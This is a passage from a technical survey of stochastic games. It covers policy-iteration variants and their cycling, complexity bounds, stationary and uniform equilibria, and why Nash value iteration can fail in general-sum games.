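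According to *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration* (Loff and Skomra, 2026), Hoffman and Karp developed the cautious version, which is named after them, in 1966 for a class of games with average rewards, and Denardo extended it to discounted games in 1967. The method fixes only player 1's policy π_1. Player 2 then faces an ordinary decision process, and solving it gives W(s), the amount that π_1 guarantees player 1 from state s. Player 1's next policy is an optimal mixture in each stage game built from W.

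A round of Hoffman-Karp never lowers player 1's guarantee. In the stage game at s, the old mixture guarantees exactly W(s), so the optimal one guarantees TW(s) ≥ W(s). With the new policy fixed, applying player 2's Bellman operator to W gives TW. Raising future values never lowers the operator's output, so repeated applications give a sequence that never decreases and converges to W', the guarantee of the new policy. Therefore W ≤ TW ≤ W' ≤ V. Since W' is at least as close to V as the value iteration update TW, each round multiplies the error by at most γ.

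Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a faster scheme in 1969. It takes an equilibrium of each stage game, fixes both players' policies and computes the value of that pair of policies, which only requires solving linear equations. In the game with value (√17 − 3)/2, starting from zero, its first two rounds give 0.5714 and 0.561555, the second off by about two millionths. Hoffman-Karp gives 0.5 and 0.556, the same as value iteration, because player 2's best reply is always to play Right and end the game.

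The speed comes at a price, since the scheme can cycle, as Jan van der Wal showed in the 1970s. One state is enough. Let γ = 0.75, and let play either stay in the state or move to a worthless one:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | reward 3, always stays | reward 6, stays with probability 1/3 |
| Bottom | reward 2, always stays | reward 1, always stays |

Starting from v = 0, the stage game is the reward table. Top is better for player 1 in both columns, so player 2 prefers Left, which gives player 1 a reward of 3 instead of 6. If both players repeat these actions for ever, the value is 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12. With v = 12, the top row of the stage game becomes 12 and 9, and the bottom row 11 and 10. The equilibrium is now Bottom and Right, which has value 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 if repeated. With v = 4, the equilibrium is Top and Left again, so the scheme alternates between 12 and 4 for ever.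 The true value is 8, from Top and Right. Hoffman-Karp finds this value in one round, because with Top fixed, player 2 compares 12 for always playing Left with 8 for always playing Right, and chooses Right.

The algorithm that fails here is Newton's method for solving V = TV. Evaluating a fixed pair of policies means replacing T by its tangent at the current point and solving the resulting linear equation. For one agent, T is a maximum of linear functions, so it bends only upwards. Each tangent lies below it, and after the first step the iterates rise steadily to the solution. With an opponent, T bends both ways. In this game T(v) has slope 0.75 up to v = 6, then 0.25 up to v = 10, and 0.75 again beyond. A step from the left-hand part overshoots the solution to 12, and the next step overshoots back to 4.

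In 1991 Filar and Tolwinski modified the method to take a full step only if that sufficiently reduces the sum over the states of the squared residuals (TV(s) − V(s))², and a shorter step otherwise. In the cycling game the residual is 2 at v = 4 and −2 at v = 12, so a full step doesn't reduce the sum, while half a step lands on 8. They published a proof that their algorithm always converges. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, found that the proof is wrong and that the algorithm can loop indefinitely, even in small games. Their repaired version, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration, is guaranteed to converge. In their experiments it outperformed the other convergent methods by several orders of magnitude.

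### How long an exact solution takes when players take turns

In a turn-based game, the minimax value reduces to a maximum in player 1's states and a minimum in player 2's. Both players have optimal policies that are pure and stationary, so V solves a linear system and is rational when the game's parameters are rational. V can therefore be computed exactly, and most work on running times concerns turn-based games.

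An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, including the digits of its numbers. Whether value iteration meets this condition can depend on whether γ is fixed in advance or is part of the input. Value iteration needs about 1/(1−γ) rounds to reduce the error by a constant factor. Writing γ = 1 − 2^−50 takes only 50 binary digits, but value iteration then needs about 10^15 rounds for each such reduction. A strongly polynomial algorithm runs in polynomial time and also uses a number of arithmetic operations bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

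For a fixed discount factor, policy iteration is strongly polynomial, as Ye proved for decision processes in 2011 and Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved for turn-based games in 2013. The proof shows that policy iteration permanently eliminates bad actions. In a state of player 1, call V(s) − Q(s,a) the loss of action a, with Q computed from the true V. If g is the largest loss among the actions of player 1's current policy, that policy guarantees at least V(s) − g/(1−γ) in every state, and no more than V(s) − g in the state where the loss occurs. Each round of Hoffman-Karp multiplies the largest shortfall from V by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, the shortfall after 22 rounds is below g in every state, because 0.9^22 < 1 − 0.9. No later policy can then use the action with loss g. So if player 1 has m state-action pairs, the method stops after at most 22m rounds, whatever the rewards are.

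Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026) improved the known bound for policy iteration by a logarithmic factor. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to a single agent who optimises against the worst case when each transition probability may differ from its estimate by up to a fixed margin. That model includes turn-based games as a special case.

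The single-agent and two-player problems long differed when γ is part of the input. A single agent's V is the smallest function with V(s) ≥ Q(s,a) for every state and action, and linear programming finds it in polynomial time for any γ. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of operations in earlier polynomial methods grew with the number of digits in the data. In November 2026 OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which therefore also solves single-agent decision processes in strongly polynomial time. The same formulation fails for two players. Player 2's states need V(s) ≤ Q(s,a) instead, so the solution is the lowest feasible point in some states and the highest in others, and lowering V in the first group also lowers it in the second.

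Without a linear program, researchers relied on value and policy iteration, which do well in practice but take exponential time on specially built games. Loff and Skomra compare this with linear programming in the 1970s, when the simplex method was fast in practice but no polynomial-time algorithm was known. They explain part of the gap for deterministic turn-based games by showing that a little noise in the payoffs usually removes the hard cases. If noise of standard deviation ρ is added to payoffs between −1 and 1, a version of policy iteration runs in time polynomial in the number of states and 1/ρ, with high probability.

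### From quasipolynomial to polynomial time

Several advances of late 2026 began with mean-payoff games, in which player 1 maximises the average reward per step instead of a discounted total. A discounted game turns into a mean-payoff game if play returns to the starting state s with probability 1−γ after every step. Between two restarts the expected total reward is V(s) and the expected number of steps is 1/(1−γ), so the average reward is (1−γ)V(s). For the single operator of the machine with a good and a worn state, V(good) = 20 becomes an average of 2 per step, which is what running gently earns. Andersson and Miltersen proved in 2009 that a polynomial-time method for any one of turn-based discounted games, stochastic mean-payoff games and simple stochastic games would give one for all three. In a simple stochastic game, two players and chance move a token around a graph, and one player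 tries to bring it to a target.

The equivalence does not extend to recovering optimal policies from the values. In a discounted turn-based game, this takes linear time given V, because any actions that attain V are optimal. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) proves that in mean-payoff games this step is as hard as solving the game from scratch. Suppose a player in state A can stay there for a reward of 0 or move to B, where every step gives a reward of 1. The optimal mean payoff from A is 1, and both actions lead to a state with that value, yet a player who always stays gets 0. With a discount factor, staying is worth γV(A), which is less than V(A), so comparing the values rules out staying.

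A preprint by OpenAI dated October 5, 2026 gives an algorithm that finds the states with a nonnegative value in any turn-based stochastic mean-payoff game. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) report in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that it takes 2^O((log L)²) operations on an input of length L. This bound is called quasipolynomial because it resembles a polynomial L^c whose exponent c grows in proportion to log L. The equivalence also gives a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for turn-based discounted games, even when γ is part of the input. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model produced the manuscripts.

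In the same month, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reached a quasipolynomial bound with a method that also covers simultaneous moves. The algorithm uses nothing about games except that T is a contraction in the largest-gap distance. With a single state, bisection is enough, because the solution lies above a trial value V if TV is above V, and at or below it otherwise. Each test halves the interval, however close γ is to 1. With many states, this test is reliable only in the state where the trial value is furthest from the solution, and V and TV are not enough to identify that state. The algorithm therefore keeps a box that contains the solution. For each state, it finds a side of the box that can safely be moved inwards, by solving smaller problems on half of the states and combining many weak tests by majority vote.

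Earlier work had found that the hard part was choosing where to evaluate T. Soleymani and Farina report that Chen, Li and Yannakakis had shown that a number of evaluations proportional to the number of states times the digits of accuracy is enough, but finding those points took exponential time. Chen, Li and Yannakakis later replaced this brute-force step with known fixed-point algorithms in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026), but the running time is still exponential in the number of states.

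Soleymani and Farina called finding a fully polynomial method a central open problem, and Lu and colleagues found one in November. They adapted a construction from OpenAI's linear-programming paper and proved that an approximate fixed point of such a map can be computed in time polynomial in the number of coordinates and the number of digits of accuracy. For a contraction, the time bound also depends on the number of digits in 1−γ, but not on 1/(1−γ) itself. Applying the method to the Shapley operator approximates the values of any discounted zero-sum game in polynomial time, including games with simultaneous moves and irrational values. In a turn-based game, the values are fractions with bounded denominators, so a sufficiently accurate approximation determines the exact solution. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) also lists a polynomial-time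 algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among that month's results.

The main theorem of Lu and colleagues gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for turn-based games in which chance decides the next state at a fixed number k of positions and every other move is deterministic. The algorithm computes exact values and optimal pure policies in N^O(2^k) operations, where N measures the size of the graph, for every discount factor and for mean payoffs. The number k must be fixed because it appears in a double exponent. When k = 0, the algorithm keeps one policy for each player. Player 1's policy guarantees a lower bound on V, player 2's gives an upper bound, and each round at least halves the largest gap between the two. For larger k, the algorithm removes chance positions one at a time, replacing each with an end state worth an unknown x and solving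 the smaller game. The expected value after the chance move, minus x, falls strictly as x rises and is zero only when x is the position's true value.

In games with simultaneous moves, a policy can serve as evidence for an approximate value even when the exact value is irrational. Once one player's policy is fixed, the opponent faces a single-agent decision process, whose value is easy to bound from above and below. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses such bounds to verify a guessed strategy in polynomial time, up to an error ε.

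### Shared rewards

Now suppose all n players receive the same reward r(s,a). They have no conflict, so they could act as a single agent whose action is the whole joint action a. The corresponding equation is

V(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') }, for every state s.

This is an ordinary Bellman optimality equation, so its operator is a contraction and value iteration converges to its unique solution, V*. V* also solves the Nash-Bellman equation. If the players choose a joint action with the highest Q-value, no player can raise the common payoff by switching actions alone, so that joint action is an equilibrium of the stage game.

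The converse fails, because Nash equilibrium only rules out changes by one player at a time. Take a game with a single state and γ = 0.9, in which two players each choose Red or Blue and both receive the amount shown:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 |

The continuation value adds 0.9v to every cell of the stage game, which leaves its equilibria unchanged. If both players choose Red, v = 2 + 0.9v, so v = 20, the solution of the joint-maximum equation. If both choose Blue, v = 10. A player who switches alone from Blue to Red gets 0 instead of 1 in that step, so neither switches. In the third equilibrium, each player chooses Red with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3 per step and gives v = 20/3. The Nash-Bellman equation therefore has the solutions 20, 10 and 20/3, even though the players agree about which is best. The ratio between the best solution and the Blue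 solution can be arbitrarily large, because if two Blues paid 0.01 instead of 1, the solution v = 10 would become v = 0.1.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) separates exact reductions of a game to a decision process, which preserve both values and solutions, from analogies that fail under identifiable conditions. The joint maximum preserves the best value but discards the other equilibria. It is an exact reduction for a team that can agree on a joint policy in advance, but an analogy for players who each optimise alone.

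Taking the joint maximum can also be seen as always selecting the equilibrium with the highest payoff. With shared rewards, this rule makes the Nash operator a contraction, because the best joint outcome is always an equilibrium of the stage game and the rule therefore selects it. In the restrain-or-take game, selecting the equilibrium with the highest total payoff still left two solutions, 10 and 1, because at the lower value the best outcome for the pair was not an equilibrium of the stage game.

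Shared rewards also make computation easier. The game's description lists a reward for every joint action, so the single-agent problem is no larger than the game, and linear programming finds a best equilibrium in polynomial time. For general-sum stochastic games, finding even one stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so researchers expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Players with a common reward can know Q and still fail to coordinate. If Blue-Blue gives a reward of 2, as Red-Red does, V = 20 is still the unique solution of the joint-maximum equation, but Q has the same highest entry for both joint actions. If player 1 then plays Red and player 2 plays Blue at every step, they get no reward. In a zero-sum game, each player can pick any optimal policy independently. Players with a common reward need a shared convention as well as Q, such as taking the first optimal joint action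 in a list they both have.

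## Why a solution exists, and where existence breaks down

When two players have opposed rewards, a contraction guarantees that the Nash-Bellman equation has a solution, and when all players share one reward, a single-agent Bellman equation provides one. General-sum games need a different argument. Fink (1964), *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, and Takahashi (1964), *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, proved that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary Nash equilibrium. Stationary equilibria are exactly the solutions of the equation, so the equation has at least one solution for every such game.

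### A fixed point among policies

The equation requires V to be one of the Nash payoffs of the stage games built from V, so V is a fixed point of a map from value functions to sets of Nash payoffs. Kakutani's theorem of 1941 finds fixed points of maps whose outputs are sets, but it needs each output set to be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its members. Sets of Nash payoffs often aren't convex. In the Battle of the Sexes, the set consists of three separate points, (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3). Fink's proof therefore looks for a fixed point among policies rather than value functions.

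A stationary policy has one probability distribution per state, so the combinations of policies for all n players form a compact set (closed and bounded, in a space of finitely many numbers). The set is also convex, because any weighted average of two combinations is again a combination. The best-reply map sends each combination π to all the combinations in which every player's policy is an optimal reply to π_-i. By Kakutani's theorem, some π belongs to its own output if the outputs are nonempty and convex and the map has a closed graph. The graph is closed if, whenever a sequence of combinations converges and optimal replies to them also converge, the limit of the replies is an optimal reply to the limit of the combinations.

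The first condition holds because, once the other players' policies are fixed, player i faces a single-agent decision process. A stationary policy is optimal in this process from every starting state exactly when, in each state, it gives positive probability only to actions that attain the maximum in the Bellman equation. Each state has at least one such action, and any mixture of them is also optimal, so the set of optimal replies is nonempty and convex.

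This step relies on the Bellman equation because payoffs are not linear in stationary policies. In the restrain-or-take game with γ = 0.8, against a partner who always restrains, always restraining is worth 10 and always taking is worth 5. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 at every step is worth 6.25, whereas linearity would give the average, 7.5.

The closed graph follows from the continuity of discounted values. For a combination π, let r_i^π be player i's expected rewards and P^π the matrix of transition probabilities between states. As Farina writes it, the value function is

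V_i = (I − γP^π)^(−1) r_i^π,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because each row of P^π sums to 1 and γ < 1, and it varies continuously with π. Now suppose that σ_i^k is optimal against π_-i^k for k = 1, 2, …, and that both sequences converge, to σ_i and π_-i. For any other policy τ_i, the value of σ_i^k against π_-i^k is at least that of τ_i. Both values converge, so the inequality also holds in the limit, and σ_i is optimal against π_-i.

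Kakutani's theorem now gives a combination in which every policy is an optimal reply to the others, which is a stationary Nash equilibrium.

In the restrain-or-take game, a combination is a pair (p, q), the probabilities that players 1 and 2 restrain in state A. Player 1's optimal reply is to take if q is below 1/2 and to restrain if q is above 1/2. If q is 1/2, every p is optimal. Player 2 replies to p in the same way. The two reply curves cross at (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1), which are the game's three solutions, with values 1, 2.5 and 10.

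The theorem guarantees a crossing but gives no procedure for reaching one. If the players start at (0.9, 0.1) and each switches to the optimal reply, they move to (0, 1) and then alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever. Fink's proof uses a contraction only to compute the value of a reply to fixed policies. The map from policies to replies jumps at 1/2, so it is not a contraction. Updating the values with the Nash operator can also cycle.

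Farina's version of the proof avoids set-valued maps. In each state, each player adds probability to every action worth more than V_i(s) against the others' current policies, in proportion to the excess, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. This map is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies. At a fixed point, no action is worth more than V_i(s). This is because V_i(s) is an average over the actions in use, so at least one of them is worth no more than V_i(s). If another action were worth more, rescaling would reduce the first action's probability, so the policies would not be at a fixed point.

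Takahashi instead looks for a fixed point among pairs (V, π). He builds stage games from V and maps the pair to each player's best payoff in those games against π_-i, together with the strategies that attain it. A fixed point of this map satisfies the Nash-Bellman equation.

Both papers cover more than finite games. In Fink's theorem, each player may have a different discount factor, and players may be restricted to a closed convex set of policies, such as those that give every action a probability of at least 1%. He also remarks that the result holds for countably many states if the rewards are bounded. Takahashi allows infinitely many actions, provided that each action set is compact and that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. Instead of using a discount factor, his games stop at every step with a probability of at least some fixed p > 0.

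### A continuum of states

In economic models the state is often a continuous quantity, such as a stock of capital. A policy is then a function on uncountably many states, and the space of such functions is compact only under a weaker kind of convergence, in which averages over sets of states converge but values at individual states need not.

Page (2016), in *Stationary Markov Equilibria for Approximable Discounted Stochastic Games*, explains how this blocks the fixed-point argument. Suppose two players face the Battle of the Sexes in every state between 0 and 1. They divide this range into short intervals of equal length, and both go north on every other interval and south on the rest, so the payoffs in each state are either (2, 1) or (1, 2). As the intervals get shorter, the payoffs averaged over any fixed range of states approach (1.5, 1.5). But (1.5, 1.5) is not a Nash payoff of the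 game, so the limit fails the equilibrium condition in every state, even though each payoff function in the sequence satisfies it everywhere.

Whether stationary equilibria exist anyway was an open question from 1976 until *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) gave a counterexample. Each state is a pair (n, y), where n is the player who moves and y is an infinite sequence of 1s and −1s. Player n chooses between two actions, and then play either ends or moves to player n+1 and the sequence y without its first entry. Player n wants to match player n+1's action if the first entry of y is 1, and to do the opposite if it is −1. The players take turns in a cycle long enough for each to ignore the payoffs from their own next turn.

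If every player has a strict preference in every state, then reversing a single entry of y, however far along the sequence, reverses the action of the player who moves now. No measurable policy can do this, because finitely many entries determine a measurable policy's action for all but an arbitrarily small share of sequences. Randomising does not help either. Two states lead to each next state, one for each possible first entry, and Levy chose the payoffs so that player n has a strict preference in at least one of them, whatever mixture player n+1 uses.

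The game doesn't even have approximate stationary equilibria when the permitted gain from deviating is small enough. This remains true after small changes to the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor.

The transitions in Levy's example are deterministic. Many economic models add noise, so that every possible distribution of the next state has a density with respect to one fixed measure. Approximate stationary equilibria then exist, and so do exact ones if the players see a public random signal at each step. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, players who both go north on heads and south on tails get (1.5, 1.5) on average. No equilibrium gives this payoff without the signal, and the fixed-point argument failed because such payoffs were missing.

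Without a signal, exact stationary equilibria can still fail to exist in noisy games. Levy's first example contained an error, which Andrew McLennan found. *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"* (Levy and McLennan, 2014) replaces the example with a game of eight players whose state is a number t between 0 and 1. At each step the state either jumps to a random point between t and 1 or moves to 1, where all rewards are zero. Two players play a game whose equilibria form a circle, and some payoffs depend on a function of t that is as irregular as the path of a Brownian motion.

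The contradiction comes from the future payoffs of two other players, which are integrals over later states and so vary too smoothly with t to follow the irregular function. The players who would have to be indifferent therefore have strict preferences in almost every state, and their choices select particular points on the circle. The sum of the squares of the two integrated payoffs would then have to keep increasing from t = 0 to t = 1. But this sum is zero at t = 1 and cannot be negative earlier, so no stationary equilibrium exists for any discount factor.

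Page attributes the failure to the circle and proves that stationary equilibria exist in a large class of games without such equilibrium sets. The class includes games in which part of the state is pure noise. He conjectures that stationary equilibria are not guaranteed to exist in any larger class.

Many more games have equilibria when strategies can depend on more than the current state. Mertens and Parthasarathy proved in *Equilibria for Discounted Stochastic Games* that discounted games with general state spaces have subgame-perfect equilibria, meaning that the strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history. Under their assumptions, payoffs and transition probabilities can depend on the state in any measurable way when the action sets are finite. To prove the result, they start with the set of all payoff vectors within the possible range, keep only the Nash payoffs of stage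 games whose future payoffs come from that set, and repeat this step indefinitely. The sets shrink to a limit in which every payoff vector is a Nash payoff of some stage game with future payoffs from the same limit set.

The players' behaviour then depends on the current state and on the payoff vector they currently expect. This vector depends on the actions that led to the state, so it can differ between two visits to the same state. The solution is therefore a set of possible payoff vectors for each state, rather than the single vector per state in the Nash-Bellman equation.

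### Dropping the discount factor

The proof of the Fink-Takahashi theorem needs γ < 1 because long-run average rewards can jump when a policy changes slightly. Suppose a player starts in a state where the reward is 0 per step. At each step, the player moves with probability x to a second state, then stays there forever with a reward of 1 per step. The long-run average reward is 1 for every positive x and 0 for x = 0.

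The recursion also stops determining the values when rewards are averaged over time instead of discounted. For a state that gives reward r and always repeats, the discounted equation is v = r + γv, which has one solution. With averaging, a single step has no weight, so the equation becomes v = v, which every number satisfies.

Dean Gillette's Big Match of 1957 shows the consequences in a zero-sum game. At each step player 1 receives one of these amounts from player 2:

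| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0, and play goes on | 1, and play goes on |
| Stop | 1 at every step for ever | 0 at every step for ever |

With discounting, and with payoffs multiplied by 1−γ to make them averages, the value is 1/2 for every γ. Player 1 stops with probability (1−γ)/(2−γ) at each step, which is about 0.09 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the recursion sets v equal to the minimax value of a table with v in both cells of the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, and every v between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation.

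No stationary policy guarantees player 1 more than 0 on average. If player 1 never stops, player 2 always plays Left. If player 1 stops with a fixed positive probability, player 2 always plays Right. Letting the probability depend on time doesn't help. If player 1 is certain to stop eventually, player 2 always plays Right. Otherwise player 2 plays Right until player 1 has almost no chance of stopping later, then always plays Left.

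David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found in 1968 that player 1 can guarantee almost 1/2 by using the history of play. Player 1 chooses a number N and tracks k, the number of times player 2 has played Right minus the number of times they have played Left. At each step player 1 stops with probability 1/(N + k + 1)². This guarantees N/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.45 for N = 9.

A one-step calculation shows why. At the start, with N = 9, player 1 stops with probability 0.01. If player 2 plays Left, player 1 gets 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise continues as if N were 8, so the guarantee is 0.01 + 0.99 × 8/18 = 0.45. If player 2 plays Right, player 1 gets 0 with probability 0.01 and otherwise continues as if N were 10, so the guarantee is 0.99 × 10/22 = 0.45. If player 1 never stops, player 2 has never played Left 9 more times than Right, so player 1's long-run average payoff is at least 1/2.

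According to *A Stay-in-a-Set Game* (2019), Mertens and Neyman showed that both players have nearly optimal strategies in every finite zero-sum game with average payoffs. These strategies are also nearly optimal in all sufficiently long finite games and for all sufficiently patient players. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026), Neyman proves a similar result for players who know the discount factor only approximately. In every finite zero-sum game, each player has a single strategy that is nearly optimal for all discount factors in a small neighbourhood, but in general this strategy must depend on the history.

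### Three players and cyclic equilibria

For general-sum games, the corresponding concept is a uniform equilibrium. Solan, in *Uniform Equilibrium*, defines a uniform equilibrium payoff as a vector g such that, for every ε > 0, some combination of strategies gives each player i at least g_i − ε and no player i can earn more than g_i + ε by deviating. The same combination must work for all discount factors close enough to 1 and all sufficiently long games of finite length. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every two-player game with finitely many states and actions has such a payoff. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) extends his result, for approximate equilibria, to any bounded measurable payoff that does not change when finitely many early steps are removed.

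With three players, a game by Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze shows that equilibria may need to change over time in a regular cycle. At each step every player either continues or quits. While all continue, everybody gets 0. When at least one player quits, the game ends with these payoffs:

| Players who quit | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
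| 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 |

The game has no stationary equilibrium without discounting. If nobody ever quits, any player can quit and get 1 instead of 0. If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 gets 0 and would get 1 by quitting. If only players 1 and 2 ever quit, player 1 gets 1 by quitting and 0 by waiting for player 2, so player 1 quits immediately. But then player 2 does better by continuing, which gives 3. The other cases with one or two quitters are the same because the payoffs are symmetric under rotation of the players.

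That leaves the case in which all three quit with positive probabilities x, y and z. None of these can be 1. If player 1 quits for certain, for instance, player 2 prefers to continue, so player 3 prefers to quit, and player 1 would then get 3 by continuing. Each player must therefore be indifferent between quitting and continuing. Player 1 gets 1 − z by quitting and z(3 − 2y)/(y + z − yz) by always continuing. Setting these equal gives y = z(2 + z)/(1 + z²), which is larger than z. By rotation, player 2's indifference requires z > x and player 3's requires x > y. These three conditions cannot all hold.

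By the Fink-Takahashi theorem, the game has stationary equilibria for every γ < 1, but their limit as γ approaches 1 need not be an equilibrium. For each γ, there is one in which all players quit with the same probability, about 0.074 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0096 for γ = 0.99. This probability goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, and the limiting policy, in which nobody ever quits, is not an equilibrium.

The equilibrium that Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze found is cyclic. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first step while the others continue, player 2 does the same at the second step, player 3 at the third, and then the cycle starts again. The expected payoffs g satisfy

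g = ½(1, 3, 0) + ¼(0, 1, 3) + ⅛(3, 0, 1) + ⅛g,

so g = (1, 2, 1). If player 1 continues at the first step, the payoffs from the second step on are (1, 1, 2). Player 1 therefore gets 1 either way. Player 2 would get 1/2 on average by quitting at the first step, compared with 2 for continuing. Player 3 gets 1 in both cases. The same check applies at every later step.

This equilibrium solves a version of the recursion in which the state includes the position in the cycle. The value vectors at the three positions are (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1). Each is a Nash payoff of the one-step game whose continuation payoff is the next vector in the cycle.

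### More players

An absorbing game has only one state that play can leave. Solan proved that every three-player absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Earlier existence proofs had found equilibria in which the players stay close to a fixed stationary policy. This approach can fail with four players, because Solan and Vieille constructed a four-player game with no approximate equilibrium of that kind.

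They then worked with sequences of payoff vectors in quitting games, which have the same continue-or-quit structure as the three-player example. Each vector must be an exact or approximate Nash payoff of the one-step game whose continuation payoffs are given by the next vector. They proved that a cyclic approximate equilibrium exists if a lone quitter always gets 1 and a player who quits together with others gets at most 1, although the cycle's length can depend on the accuracy required. *The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues, 2026) also uses a recursion over payoffs, in this case to characterise some of the equilibrium payoffs of quitting games.

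It is still unknown whether every finite game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff, a question Neyman calls "a foundational open problem in game theory". The latest advances concern special classes of games. In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026) proved in November that every three-player stopping game has approximate equilibria. In a stopping game, the payoffs depend on who stops first and when. They don't know whether the result holds for more players in general, but they proved that it does if the players keep observing enough new random information, such as a fair coin toss at every step. The players can use the tosses to coordinate on whose turn it is to stop.

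Existence also holds for any number of players if we change the solution concept or the timing. Solan and Vieille proved that every finite stochastic game has a uniform correlated equilibrium payoff, in which a device sends each player private recommendations during play. The device bases these on its own earlier signals, without information about what the players have done. According to *Continuous-time stochastic games*, every game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform equilibrium payoff if time is continuous.

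## Why repeated updating can fail in general-sum games

The Fink-Takahashi theorem guarantees that the Nash-Bellman equation has a solution but does not show how to find one. The obvious method to try is value iteration, using a Nash payoff of each stage game in place of the maximum or minimax value.

If the values settle, the result is reliable. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) notes that when no value changes by more than ε from one round to the next, no player can gain more than εγ/(1−γ) by deviating from the last policy. But the values need not settle, and Garrido-Merchán gives three separate reasons: equilibrium payoffs can change much more than the payoffs of the stage game, a stage game can have several equilibria, and the Q-values may not determine the policy.

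### Equilibrium payoffs can jump

In the restrain-or-take game with γ = 0.8, suppose both players start with the same guess v for the value of state A. If v is above 2.5, both restrain and the next value is 2 + 0.8v. If v is below 2.5, both take and the next value is 1.

| First guess | Values in the next three rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2.6 | 4.08, 5.264, 6.211 | 10 |
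| 3 | 4.4, 5.52, 6.416 | 10 |

The guesses 2.4 and 2.6 are 0.2 apart, but after one round of updating the values are 3.08 apart. A contraction with factor 0.8 would have reduced the gap to at most 0.16. Starting from 2.499 and 2.501, the gap grows from 0.002 to about 3, so no fixed factor bounds the growth. The choice between equilibria doesn't cause this, because each of these stage games has only one equilibrium. Repeated updating doesn't reach the third solution, 2.5, because guesses on either side of it move away.

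At v = 2.5, player 1 is indifferent between restraining and taking, but player 2 gets 3 more if player 1 restrains. A tiny change in player 1's Q-values can therefore change player 2's payoff by 3. This cannot happen with a single agent, because there is no other player to affect, or in a zero-sum game, because a switch that leaves player 1's payoff unchanged also leaves player 2's unchanged.

If the players' guesses differ, the values may never settle. From the guesses (3, 0), player 1 restrains and player 2 takes, which gives (1.2, 3). Player 1 then takes and player 2 restrains, which gives (3.48, 1.2), and the next round gives (1.392, 3.48). The values approach a cycle between (25/7, 10/7) and (10/7, 25/7), or about 3.57 and 1.43. In this cycle, the players alternate between taking and restraining for as long as the game stays in A. The player whose turn it is to restrain gets 10/7 and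 would get 1 by taking, while the other gets 25/7 and would get 22/7 by restraining. Neither gains by deviating, but this is not a stationary equilibrium because the policies change at every step.

An equilibrium payoff can also change too much without jumping. In this game, player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 9, 1 | 1, 0 |

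In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/2, and player 1 gets 5. Now add 0.1 to player 1's payoffs in the top row. To keep player 1 indifferent, player 2 must play Left with probability 0.45 instead of 0.5. Player 1 does better in both rows when player 2 plays Left, so player 1's equilibrium payoff falls to 4.6. If player 1's payoffs in the bottom row also fall by 0.1, the equilibrium payoff falls to 4.1. Changes of 0.1 in the payoffs have then changed the value by 0.9, and a discount factor of 0.9 does not offset this ninefold increase. Neyman's derivation of the single-agent inequality requires that higher future values never lower the present value. That condition fails here, because raising player 1's top-row payoffs lowers player 1's equilibrium payoff.

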